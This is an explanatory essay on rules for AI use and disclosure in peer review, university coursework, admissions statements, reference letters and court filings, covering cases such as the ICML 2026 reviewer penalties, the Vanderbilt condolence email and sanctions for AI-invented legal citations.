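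That is a problem for a responsibility rule, because a chatbot's list of a paper's weaknesses, like the student's coursework, may contain no error for anyone to catch. Editors also ask several reviewers to get independent opinions, and if three reviewers consult the same chatbot, the editors may in effect get only one opinion.

### What journals and funders tell reviewers

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy on AI or ask permission before using it. Those who use AI should tell the journal and make sure the content is valid. These provisions deal with leaks and errors more than with the reviewer's own judgement. A reviewer with the journal's permission and a secure tool could have AI draft the whole report without breaching them, if she disclosed it and checked the result.

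ICMJE's guidance is also unclear about whose permission a reviewer needs. In its general principles, ICMJE tells reviewers not to upload a manuscript to an insecure system without the authors' explicit permission. In its guidance for reviewers, the journal's explicit permission seems to be enough, so an author who objects might have no say.

Funders have written more detailed rules. The table compares the ICMJE and NIH rules with those in three other documents: the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Notice to Research Community* (2023); *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder; and the Australian Research Council's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC's grants programs* (2026).

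| Body | Putting the submission into an AI tool | Using AI on the review itself |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Only where the tool keeps it confidential, or with permission | As the journal allows, with disclosure |
| NIH | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| NSF | Prohibited unless NSF has approved the tool | No separate limit |
| UKRI | Prohibited | To refine language only |
| Australian Research Council | Prohibited for public tools, as a serious breach of confidentiality | For grammar, spelling, formatting and readability only |

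NSF's rule is almost entirely about confidentiality. No generative AI tool met the agency's confidentiality standards when it wrote the rule, but if one were approved, a reviewer could ask it what to think of a proposal without breaking the rule. UKRI bars assessors from using AI to understand, summarise or evaluate an application, and the Australian Research Council tells them not to use it to help form an opinion of an application's quality. Both let assessors polish their writing with AI, so neither can treat signs of AI in the prose as proof of a breach.

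The Australian rule used to be stricter. According to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise integrity”*, the council banned AI in 2023 after researchers complained about assessors' reports, one of which ended with the words "regenerate response". Since April 2026 the council has let assessors polish their reports with AI, and its policy allows it to ask them about their AI use. If it suspects improper use, it removes the assessment before any investigation. This protects applicants from assessments made by a chatbot, but an applicant may also lose a favourable review that a person wrote unaided. NIH has kept its ban and reminded reviewers of it in May (NIH, 2026).

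Funders allow themselves more use of AI than they allow reviewers. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, which several British funders including UKRI revised in June 2026, forbids reviewers to enter confidential applications into generative AI tools. The funders say they may process applications with data-protected AI tools themselves, but not to make funding decisions. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* describes a pilot at the US government health research agency in which secure models organise and summarise submissions for human experts to evaluate.

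This makes sense as a precaution against leaks, because the funder controls the tool. It fits less well with the concern about judgement, because a summary influences what an expert notices first. That is presumably why UKRI doesn't let its assessors ask for one.

### How many reviews AI writes

The American Association for Cancer Research banned generative AI from peer review at its journals in late 2023. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, two of its staff, Evanko and Di Natale, ran a detector over 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten of those journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector wrongly flagged four of the 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release, or 0.03%. It flagged 348 of the 7,211 comments from 2024, or 4.8%. At the earlier error rate, about two of those 348 would be false alarms.

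The number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the ban took effect, then went back to rising steadily. The detector could not distinguish text written entirely by AI from text that AI had translated or edited, so the 4.8% does not show how many reviewers had let AI judge the paper for them. It does suggest that the ban had little lasting effect.

The highest estimate is for ICLR, a machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. Its 2026 policy let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar if they disclosed it, but a reviewer who had AI write an entire review risked breaking the code of ethics. Pangram classified all the reviews on a five-step scale from fully human to fully AI-generated. It rated 15,899 of them (21%) fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. One author had reported receiving 40 AI-generated questions from a single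 reviewer.

Pangram tested the method on reviews from 2022 and labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly AI-edited. The company has a product to sell, but the test is sensible and shows that the tool rarely labels unaided reviews as AI-generated. It cannot show how often the tool labels a review "fully AI-generated" when a person formed the opinion and a chatbot reworded it, because reviewers were not yet using ChatGPT in 2022. Karr and colleagues' restyled abstracts suggest that this happens, so the 21% is better evidence that AI worded the reviews than that it judged the papers.

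Pangram offers some evidence about whether AI affected reviewers' judgement. The more AI text a review contained, the higher the reviewer's score for the paper. Pangram argues that average scores should have matched if reviewers had only used AI to rephrase their own views. But reviewers who rely on AI may already differ from the rest. Someone who has barely read a paper may well give it a safe, generous score with or without a chatbot.

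Random assignment would separate these explanations. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed an experiment for its 2026 meeting that randomly decides, paper by paper, whether a participating reviewer works unaided or may consult a model built into the reviewing site. Some reviewers with access get structured guidance and others get very little. Because the conference supplies the tool, confidentiality is largely not a concern, and the experiment can measure how AI affects the reviews.

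ICLR's organisers chose not to penalise AI use as such. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* explains that detectors are imperfect and that a reviewer might have sound views and need help only with the writing. The organisers ran two detectors over all the reviews and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, which reviews both tools had flagged as entirely AI-written. The chairs treated this as one sign of a poor review, alongside older signs such as brevity. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flag for poor work lose their place in the reviewer pool.

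### The rejections at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did punish AI use itself, but only by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Its organisers had doubted that a single rule would work for everyone. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey sent to 500 past reviewers, of whom 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred a looser policy. As authors, about half wanted a ban for reviews of their own papers. So few replies give only a rough picture, but they suggested that opinion was divided, and ICML adopted both policies.

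Policy A prohibited AI at every stage, except for what is built into search engines and spell checkers. According to ICML, Policy B let reviewers enter a paper into a tool that does not train on the data and keeps it only for a limited time. They could ask the tool to explain concepts, find related work and polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. These limits on tools and tasks addressed the objections about confidentiality and judgement, respectively. The organisers admitted that they could not realistically enforce the restriction on tools. They also knew that allowing polishing would stop some detection methods from revealing a breach.

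Authors stated whether their paper required Policy A, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. ICML then assigned each reviewer a policy, giving Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either. For each submission, the authors also had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer", so that people who receive reviews also write them. Anyone whose own paper required Policy A had to be willing to review under it.

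In March 2026 the organisers announced the results of their checks in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They reported that 506 reviewers assigned to Policy A had used AI in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. ICML deleted all the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each one's reviews were AI-written. The announcement first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, an error the organisers corrected on 26 March.

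Before review began, the organisers put a hidden mark in each submitted file, designed to leave a recognisable trace in a review that a model wrote from that file. They did not rely on an ordinary AI-text detector, and a person checked every flagged review. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method would wrongly flag even one review under Policy A. It is much less reliable at finding every breach, because not every model responded to the mark and a reviewer who knew about it could get round it. The organisers say it may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gives the file to a model and pastes in the answer.

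The 1% is therefore a minimum. It is a share of a total that includes Policy B reviews, which could not count as violations, so the rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The gap between 1% at ICML and 21% at ICLR does not show that asking reviewers to agree to a ban works, because Pangram checked every ICLR review for AI wording, while ICML checked only some of its reviews for one kind of trace.

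### Whether to reject a reviewer's own paper

The first argument for the penalty is that the reviewers had agreed to Policy A, which they could have refused. Many authors had also submitted their papers on the understanding that no AI would review them. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that a reviewer who broke the AI policy might lose every paper on which they were an author, "regardless of the merit of the submission". Deleting the review would have been a much weaker penalty, because the reviewer would have saved several hours' work and lost only an anonymous report. If authors earn their reviews by reviewing others, someone who submits a chatbot's report has not done their fair share.

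The main objection to rejecting a reviewer's own paper is that most papers have several authors, and only one of them wrote the review. A doctoral student may lose a place at a major conference because a supervisor pasted in a chatbot's answer. The co-authors nominated the reviewer, but they had little chance to prevent the breach because ICML showed the assigned policy only to the reviewer. The rejection also doesn't reflect the quality of the research, which may have been excellent.

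The penalty was also uneven. One flagged review was enough to get a paper rejected, though about nine in ten of the reviewers caught had no detected AI use in at least half of their reviews. The 108 caught reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers lost no papers. A Policy B reviewer who had AI write an entire review also broke the rules, but this check led to no action against anyone under Policy B. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a personal account, shows why that matters. Its author earned a Gold Reviewer listing while reviewing under Policy B, and also received a hostile review that was "almost certainly" amplified by AI.

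ICML said it was not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the intentions behind them. That is consistent with enforcing a promise, but it means a reviewer who thought hard about a paper and then broke the rule received the same penalty as one who never opened it. Some other authors lost reviews late in the process, and the organisers expected some reviewers whose papers they had rejected to stop responding.

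A reviewer's agreement not to use AI justifies a heavy penalty for that reviewer, but the co-authors made no such agreement. A ban on the reviewer's future submissions would fall more on the person who broke the promise, and new collaborators would at least know about the ban before they started work. After a finding of misconduct involving AI, UKRI can reject a current application that names the person or bar that person from applying for any period, including indefinitely.

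## Universities: student declarations, application statements and reference letters

ICML let its reviewers choose between two AI policies, but students rarely get a choice, and the rules may differ between modules. A student's declaration that coursework is their own can be false even if everything in the work is correct. University applicants also sign statements, and staff sign reference letters and messages to the campus.

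### What students now declare

The *Academic Integrity Declaration* for one master's research project bans AI from the text of the report. Students sign a statement that they wrote it "entirely on my own, using my own words, reasoning, and judgment". A student who writes a passage in another language and has a chatbot translate it breaks the rule, because the English words are not the student's. Minor language mistakes are acceptable. Students may use AI elsewhere in the project, for example to write and test code, if they name each tool and say which parts of the work it influenced.

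UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, requires an AI statement from students. They accept sole responsibility for their work and either list the AI tools they used or tick a box that reads "I did not use any GenAI tools (including Grammarly, Notion, translation tools, etc.)". A student who ticks the box, forgetting that she used Grammarly, has made a false declaration even if she used it only to correct commas.

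Other universities set a permitted level of AI use for each assignment. Many use the AI Assessment Scale, which has five levels from "No AI" to "AI Exploration" (Micallef and Petrovska, 2026, *Structuring Transparency*). The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* describes tiers that apply across its engineering and physical sciences faculty, while arts and humanities modules each have their own system. Students declare whether they used AI and confirm that they followed the university's policy.

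Some forms keep the old wording and add to it. The *Disclosure Statement for Students* (2025) has students declare that the coursework is "my own original work" and then fill in a table of what they used AI for. Students don't agree on how much AI use they can list before the first declaration becomes false. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report based on focus groups and a survey of 1,055 UK students, found at least five readings of "your own work". Some students think the ideas must be theirs, and others think the writing must be.

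Outright bans have become uncommon. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 55 policy documents, most of them from universities. Four prohibit AI by default, 24 permit it within limits and 14 leave the decision to teaching staff. Thirty-one of the 55 set out graded categories of use. Almost half of the documents are British and one person did the coding, so the counts are only a rough guide to universities in general. Most documents that permit AI require a declaration. Some specify a general statement, while the University of Toronto and others ask for an appendix of prompts and outputs.

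### Declarations that students leave blank

In the most widely cited study of compliance, Chahna Gonsalves examined a coursework coversheet with a compulsory AI declaration at King's Business School in London. According to Micallef and Petrovska, 74% of students did not complete the declaration. In interviews, students attributed this to fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and peer influence. They saw completing it as close to admitting plagiarism.

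Accounts of the study differ on whom the 74% covers. Micallef and Petrovska give it as a share of all students, in which case some of the 74% had nothing to declare and merely skipped a form. Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?*, an article that draws on an interview with Gonsalves, gives it as a share of students who had used AI, in which case about three in four AI users broke the rule. Neither account gives the number of students.

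Students at King's had some reason to be nervous about the coversheet. Their students' union, KCLSU, told them not to panic because it was "not a trick question". But the student newspaper Roar News reported that AI had come up in 55 cases before the misconduct committee since 2022, and that King's had expelled ten students in cases where AI misuse was a major reason. Those cases concerned misuse, but a student who is unsure what counts as misuse may not want to volunteer information.

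*AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025), a report from the London School of Economics, describes an operations management course in 2023/24 where students were asked twice whether they had used AI. At first, 37 of 219 students (17%) declared that they had. When asked again, 55 of the other 182 changed their answer to yes, which raised the share to 42%. The original declaration had therefore missed at least 55 AI users, about 60% of those who eventually declared their use. Some of the 55 may have been hiding their use, and others may not have thought of their software as AI, since Grammarly was one of the two most popular tools.

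The larger recent surveys measure whether students obey rules on AI, not whether they complete declarations. Gow and Illingworth's *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 UK students. Over 10% admitted using generative AI for all or most assessments even when told not to, and another 20% admitted sometimes doing so. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) covers a later paper from the same project, with more than 6,000 respondents. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, and 5.2% of habitual users admitted that they used it always or most of the time when told not to. Students who break the rules have reason to understate it, so the true rates of rule-breaking are probably higher.

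Nobody can yet work out what share of AI users declare their use, because survey estimates of how many people use AI differ. The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026) reports that 94% of 1,054 UK undergraduates surveyed used AI, whereas 30% of Gow and Illingworth's respondents did not use generative AI.

Students' reluctance to disclose AI use seems to be mostly about the people who mark their work. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), students rated their comfort with disclosing it at 3.47 on average to other students and 2.77 to lecturers. One postgraduate told Wonkhe that a tutor had encouraged students to use AI as a guide, but that they then had to sign a declaration that they had not used it. Another student asked her department what an assignment allowed, and it sent her to the academic integrity lead, who also ran the module. He told her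 to ask the academic integrity lead. She gave up and stayed up all night to do the work without AI. The focus groups were made up of student representatives, who may notice bad policy more than most students, but their accounts fit the reasons Gonsalves heard.

Students also fear for their marks. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* suggests they have reason to, though it is unclear how academics take declared use into account. The LSE report found no significant difference in grades between students who declared AI use and those who did not. That is mildly reassuring, but AI may have improved some essays enough to offset a penalty from markers.

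### Whether a better form would help

Micallef and Petrovska want to replace the single yes-or-no question with a form that, for written work, lists six kinds of help, from planning to polishing. For each, students say whether they used AI, rate the extent as minor, moderate or extensive, and give example prompts. Micallef and Petrovska want students to treat the form as a description of how they worked rather than a confession. A lecturer could at least see from the form whether AI had corrected an essay or written it, which answers to open questions tend not to reveal. Micallef and Petrovska cite a study by Maguire and colleagues in which many students described similar editing and proofreading and few explained how AI had shaped their reasoning, much as in the disclosures to ICLR. They have not yet tested whether their own form does better, and they acknowledge that it still relies on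 students to report accurately.

An article in Times Higher Education argues that acknowledging AI use proves nothing about integrity, because a student could meet the requirement by admitting that AI generated the whole assignment or by falsely writing "I did not use AI". The objection is weaker where the lecturer limits AI use, because a student who admits to generating the whole essay has admitted to breaking the rule. But very few students will admit that if it leads to a penalty. Jeannie Marie Paterson of the University of Melbourne told Kohli that disclosure should not be the only basis for penalising students, because that would give those who lie an advantage over those who don't. If universities follow this advice, they will learn more from declarations about how students work, but the declarations will do little to enforce the rules.

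Even a complete and honest declaration does not make up for learning the student skipped. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Students with unguided access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, but about 17% lower in an exam without AI. A tutoring version with safeguards raised practice scores further and avoided the loss in the exam. School mathematics is quite different from a university essay, but the trial shows that good coursework can be poor evidence of what a student has learned.

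Ansari therefore argues that a limit on AI in unsupervised work needs a separate check, such as an oral examination, and 21 of the 55 policies mention checks on the spoken explanation or the working process. Students told Wonkhe that when they expected to have to explain their work, they had AI test them and challenge their arguments. Some described working on autopilot when they did not expect this. These accounts are self-reported, and oral checks also have drawbacks. One mature student said that an interview-style assessment had distressed many of the class, and that she could show what she knew better in writing than in speech.

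### What applicants certify

Applicants sign for a much shorter text, which universities read to learn about them. The UK admissions service UCAS and the Common Application, a form that many US colleges share, ask about authorship. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) also does so through AMCAS, its service for medical school applicants, and ERAS, its service for doctors applying for residencies (hospital training posts).

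| Service | What it asks of the applicant | AI help that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCAS | To declare that the statement "hasn't been copied or provided from another source, including artificial intelligence software" | Ideas, structure and readability |
| Common Application | To certify that everything is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented" | Its fraud clause lists none |
| AMCAS | To certify that the final version is "a true reflection of my own work" | Brainstorming, proofreading and editing |
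| ERAS | To submit a final version that "should represent your own work", according to its guidance | Brainstorming, proofreading and editing |

The UCAS wording comes from UCAS's guide for applicants, and the list of accepted uses from HEPI's *Can I use AI in my personal statement?* (2024). UCAS's terms list AI, alongside friends and writing services, as a possible source of copied material, and allow UCAS to notify the applicant's school. Thacker (2026), in *Every College Uses the Common App. Most Ignore Its AI Rules*, quotes the Common Application's certification. The Common Application's fraud policy, which Notre Dame and Brown University both quote, also forbids applicants to pass off "the substantive content or output" of an AI system as their own original work. At Notre Dame, a breach can lead to the loss of an offer or to expulsion. The AMCAS and ERAS wording comes from AAMC's *Certification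 Statements* and *Personal Statement*.

Suppose an applicant types notes about a summer working in a care home, and a chatbot turns them into 300 words. The UCAS declaration rules this out because another source provided the text, even though the experience is the applicant's own. The Common Application's clause probably does too, since it covers an AI's "output" as well as its content. A residency applicant might tell herself that the chatbot only edited her notes, but a medical school applicant would find that harder to claim, because AMCAS also has applicants certify that all their writing is their own.

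If an applicant writes the 300 words herself and asks an AI for a smoother version, UCAS and both AAMC services seem to accept it. It is unclear whether the Common Application does, because "substantive" in its AI clause could describe only "content" or both "content" and "output".

AMCAS has already relaxed its rule. Applicants for entry in 2024 had to certify that their essays were not the product of AI at all. Permitting some AI help is fairer in one respect, because wealthier applicants have long had parents, teachers and paid editors to improve their essays. But the more a chatbot improves an essay, the less the reader learns about the applicant. Employers face the same trade-off with cover letters.

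### Reference letters

A referee vouches that she knows the candidate and that the praise is her own opinion. Under the AAMC guidance for letters about medical school and residency applicants, she may have AI write the first draft, but she remains the author and is responsible for what the letter says. The guidance has no rule on disclosing the AI's help, but it advises referees to consult their institution's AI policies. It also tells them to use AI "only to articulate an assessment you have already developed" through direct contact with the candidate. Peer reviewers for NIH may not have a chatbot draft their critiques, even after they have read the application. The AAMC's looser rule makes some sense, because a chatbot can critique an application on its own but has no information about how a student behaved on a ward unless the referee supplies it.

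AAMC's *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter* describes two doctors who use AI to draft these letters. Lisa Daniels Torrisi writes rough notes, and AI turns them into paragraphs. Ronald Rodriguez dictates observations in no particular order, for instance that a student is kind and shows initiative, and gets back an organised draft in about 30 seconds. Before AI he would open an old letter, change the name and add a few remarks, so he considers the new letters more personal. Dana Dunleavy of the AAMC worries about referees who upload someone's Facebook profile and tell the AI to write about that person.

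Rodriguez's method still has the same weakness as the homeowner's witness statement. If a referee types "shows initiative" and the draft says that the student "led the project", she may leave it in because it sounds right, and the student is unlikely to complain. The AAMC warns that drafts may be exaggerated, overly enthusiastic or generic, and may describe candidates from different backgrounds in different terms. It advises referees to compare their drafts across applicants.

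Evidence on how AI-written reference letters differ from human ones is thin, and the results conflict. In a study at West Virginia University, AI rewrote reference letters for seven residency applicants, and ten faculty members, who did not know this, rated the AI versions higher overall. Robert Snedegar, who ran the study, had hoped to show the opposite. In a 2024 study at a Canadian hospital, three programme directors compared 13 human letters with versions by ChatGPT and preferred the human ones. In a third study, of letters for faculty promotions, reviewers could not tell any difference in quality.

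These studies measure how well the letters read. In the West Virginia study, AI rewrote letters by people who knew the candidates, so the study tested AI more as an editor than as a source of opinions. Selection committees also need to know whether they can still tell strong candidates from weak ones once AI has drafted all the letters. Lukewarm references are useful to them but may disappear if every draft is warm and fluent.

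Schoolteachers use AI for references too. GradPilot, a company that sells essay reviews, cites a Foundry10 survey in which 31% of teachers had used AI to write a recommendation letter. The school newspaper Heschel Helios reports that Naviance, the portal the school's teachers use to submit references, began offering to write them with AI for the 2025–26 admissions cycle. The article's student author objects that references are valuable only because they are personal. Daniels Torrisi thinks referees should tell students and the institutions receiving the letters that they used AI. Rodriguez says there is some stigma in admitting to AI help with something everyone assumes a person did alone.

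### The Vanderbilt message

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Days later, the equity, diversity and inclusion office at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's school of education, emailed the college's students and staff about the shooting. Two deans and a graduate student signed the message, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). Small print at the bottom called it a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication". Academic writers use "personal communication" to cite letters and conversations.

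Associate Dean Nicole Joseph apologised the next day. She said the office believed in the email's message of inclusivity, but that using ChatGPT in a time of sorrow "contradicts the values that characterize Peabody College" (Vanderbilt Hustler, *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, 2023). Two associate deans then stepped back from their duties during a review (Castillo, *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*, 2023).

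The signers had disclosed their use of AI, and the apology did not withdraw anything in the email, so it would have complied with both a responsibility rule and a disclosure rule. But its readers already knew about the shooting, and a message of condolence could comfort them only as a sign that people at the college had stopped to think about them. They learned from the small print that the signers had left much of that thinking to a machine. Laith Kayat, a student whose sister attended Michigan State, told the student paper that there was a "sick and twisted irony to making a computer write your message about community", as quoted by HuffPost.

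Other faults in the text may have added to the anger. 6abc notes that it seemed less personal than a statement from the vice provost the day before, and The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* reports that it named no Vanderbilt service that students could contact for support. ChatGPT was also less than three months old, and people may be less shocked by such a message now. Even so, a dull email written by a member of staff would probably not have needed an apology. University leaders often sign condolences drafted by a human assistant, but that assistant has at least thought about the people who will read them.

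The office would have avoided most of the trouble if it had left out the small print, but students would have been misled into thinking the email contained the signers' own reflections.

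## Lawyers' court filings: responsibility without a general duty to disclose

A judge reading a brief, the written argument that a lawyer files for a client, needs the cases it cites to exist and to support the argument, because the outcome may depend on them. The judge does not need the lawyer to have written the brief personally.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to sign every pleading, motion and other paper, and people who represent themselves to sign their own. By presenting a paper, they certify that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. They also certify that the paper has no improper purpose,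 such as harassment. The court may sanction a lawyer who breaches the rule, and normally the law firm too, but only as much as needed to deter a repeat.

A lawyer who signs a filing under the federal courts' Rule 11, which long predates ChatGPT, therefore vouches for having checked it as well as for its argument. She may still have kept that promise if she misjudged how far a real case goes, but almost certainly not if she cited a case that does not exist, because looking it up would have exposed the error. It makes no difference whether the citation came from a chatbot, a junior or her own memory. A brief written entirely by AI also complies with Rule 11 if the lawyer checked it and the arguments are sound.

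The first famous test was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers gave a Manhattan federal court a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them in June 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). He attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first imported the invented decision's full text, including links to other fake cases, but replaced it with an image within days.

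Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library. Newer tools probably do better. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases against lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 34 cases with a named tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, six a Westlaw product and three a Lexis product. Lawyers' responsibility is the same whichever tool they used. Choudhury's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* reports that the Bar Council of India, which regulates the country's advocates, told parliament that "the machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court".

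### Disclosing AI use and confirming citations

A number of US judges have added to Rule 11 with standing orders, which apply to every case a judge hears. Some orders require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and some require them to confirm that they checked the citations. A court can impose either duty without the other. The table draws on UNC Law Library for Florida and, for the other existing rules, on *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales.

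| Court | Must the lawyer mention AI use? | Must the lawyer confirm the citations? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas, briefs | Yes, on the first page. The judge may ask which parts AI prepared | Not under the disclosure rule |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Yes, naming the tool, how it was used and the exact passages | Yes, every one |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales, written submissions | Indirectly, because AI use triggers the duty to confirm | Yes, if AI was used |
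| Singapore | Only if the court asks | The court may ask for a declaration that the lawyer followed its guidance |
| Florida state courts, from 2026 | The verification clause does not mention AI | Yes, that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |
| England and Wales, as proposed in October 2026 | No | No separate statement |

The Civil Justice Council's final report recommended against any general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claim or defence), skeleton arguments (an advocate's written outline) or other advocacy documents. It also rejected a general duty to name the tools (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*). Parties would not need the court's permission to use AI (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026). The document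 would only need to bear the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The Council wants stricter rules for evidence and a new practice direction that brings together what courts already expect of lawyers who use AI and how they can punish misuse. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules has yet to act on these recommendations.

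In the interim report, the working group reasoned that lawyers may soon find it hard to say when they used AI, because it is becoming part of ordinary legal software. A duty to declare its use would require a line between generating text, searching for cases and correcting spelling, and the group's members could not agree on whether AI research software should concern them. The group also worried that a declaration would raise more questions for the court and add to delays.

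Widespread use strengthens this case. Hicks reports that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI at work, and that 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said in a 2026 survey that they used it. If nearly every brief in northern Texas carried an AI heading, the headings would be as uninformative as most ICLR disclosures.

A judge can also check a brief without knowing how the lawyer wrote it. Unlike a journal article, a brief rests largely on published material, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up the cases. A responsibility rule therefore suits court filings better than the other documents covered so far, though it doesn't always work. The AI Hallucination Cases tracker, kept by HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, attributes false citations to both the prosecutor and the judge in a Georgia criminal case. The state's Supreme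 Court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026. An opponent without a lawyer may be unable to check a brief.

A good argument for disclosure is that a question on the filing form can reach a lawyer before she misleads the court, whereas Rule 11 punishes her afterward. Pfefferkorn found many lawyers who had not understood that AI tools could be wrong, and notes that dozens of new cases appeared in Charlotin's tracker after the American Bar Association warned lawyers about generative AI in a formal opinion in July 2024. She suggests that nothing may work until every court requires every lawyer to declare that they understand the tools can be wrong and have taught their staff the same, and until every state bar requires training. She also expects that some lawyers would sign the declaration and file invented cases anyway.

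This argument supports a duty to confirm the citations better than a duty to disclose AI use. A lawyer who must state that every case exists has a reason to open each one, whether or not she thinks of her research software as AI. Florida's wording would also cover a citation she had copied wrongly from a textbook. But Rule 11 already makes her promise much the same thing, and a lawyer who signs one statement without reading it would probably sign a second the same way. English judges have a less burdensome option. Their October 2025 guidance says that lawyers who use AI responsibly need not normally mention it, but that until the profession is used to the technology, judges may sometimes have to ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have checked their citations.

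A finished brief does not show whether the lawyer pasted a client's secrets into a public chatbot, and checking its citations would not reveal this either. Judge Arteaga's requirement to disclose the tool and how it was used might. But the lawyer owes the duty of confidence to the client, who would learn more from talking with the lawyer than from a notice to the judge.

### Punishing the error and punishing the lie

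English courts can respond to false citations by publicly rebuking the lawyer, making a costs order, striking out the case, referring the lawyer to a regulator, starting contempt proceedings or calling in the police. The High Court set out these powers in 2025 in *Ayinde*, its leading ruling on AI misuse by lawyers. In the United States, most penalties are still modest. Among the 50 most recent decisions on Charlotin's tracker in early May 2026, nine of the 18 involving lawyers imposed a financial penalty, from $1,000 to $17,200. None of the 28 involving people who represented themselves did, and most of those people received a warning.

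Some penalties have become much heavier during 2026. In June a disciplinary tribunal in Ontario ordered a suspended lawyer to pay C$31,150 towards the regulator's costs. The previous Canadian record in an AI case was C$17,550, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). The lawyer, who represented himself, had used AI to prepare two written arguments and two affidavits without checking the output. The tribunal called this a "significantly aggravating factor" in his conduct, so the order was not solely a response to invented citations. He had also lost the motions in which he filed the documents, and costs orders commonly follow a loss.

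In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* reports that her submissions cited cases that did not exist, invented paragraphs in real judgments and used genuine case law in ways that contradicted her own arguments. She acknowledged using AI but described the mistakes as "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". The court found a repeated pattern and said she had not checked some of the citations at all. It also counted the considerable time it spent verifying her submissions as harm to the administration of justice. The bar does not extend to the second lawyer in the case, whereas co-authors lost their papers under the ICML penalty.

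Neither the Ontario order nor the European ruling, as reported, rested on a finding that the lawyer had lied. A tribunal may treat a lie very differently, as a Toronto case shows. *‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026) describes a sole practitioner with a clean 30-year record who used ChatGPT to write an argument in a family case. The judge could not find several of the cases it cited and asked whether she had used ChatGPT. She said no. When he ordered her to explain why he should not hold her in contempt, she wrote that her staff had used it without her knowledge, apologised and promised at least six hours of training in ethics and technology. The judge accepted the apology.

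She told the same story to an investigator from the regulator and declined to name the member of staff, who did not exist. She had employed no associate since 2020. She eventually admitted that she had prepared the document herself and had not known that AI could invent cases until the judge confronted her. In July 2026 the tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay the regulator $10,000. It found that using AI was not misconduct in itself, but that failing to verify the result was. It was "concerned" by her reckless reliance on the invented cases but "extremely troubled" by her repeated lies.

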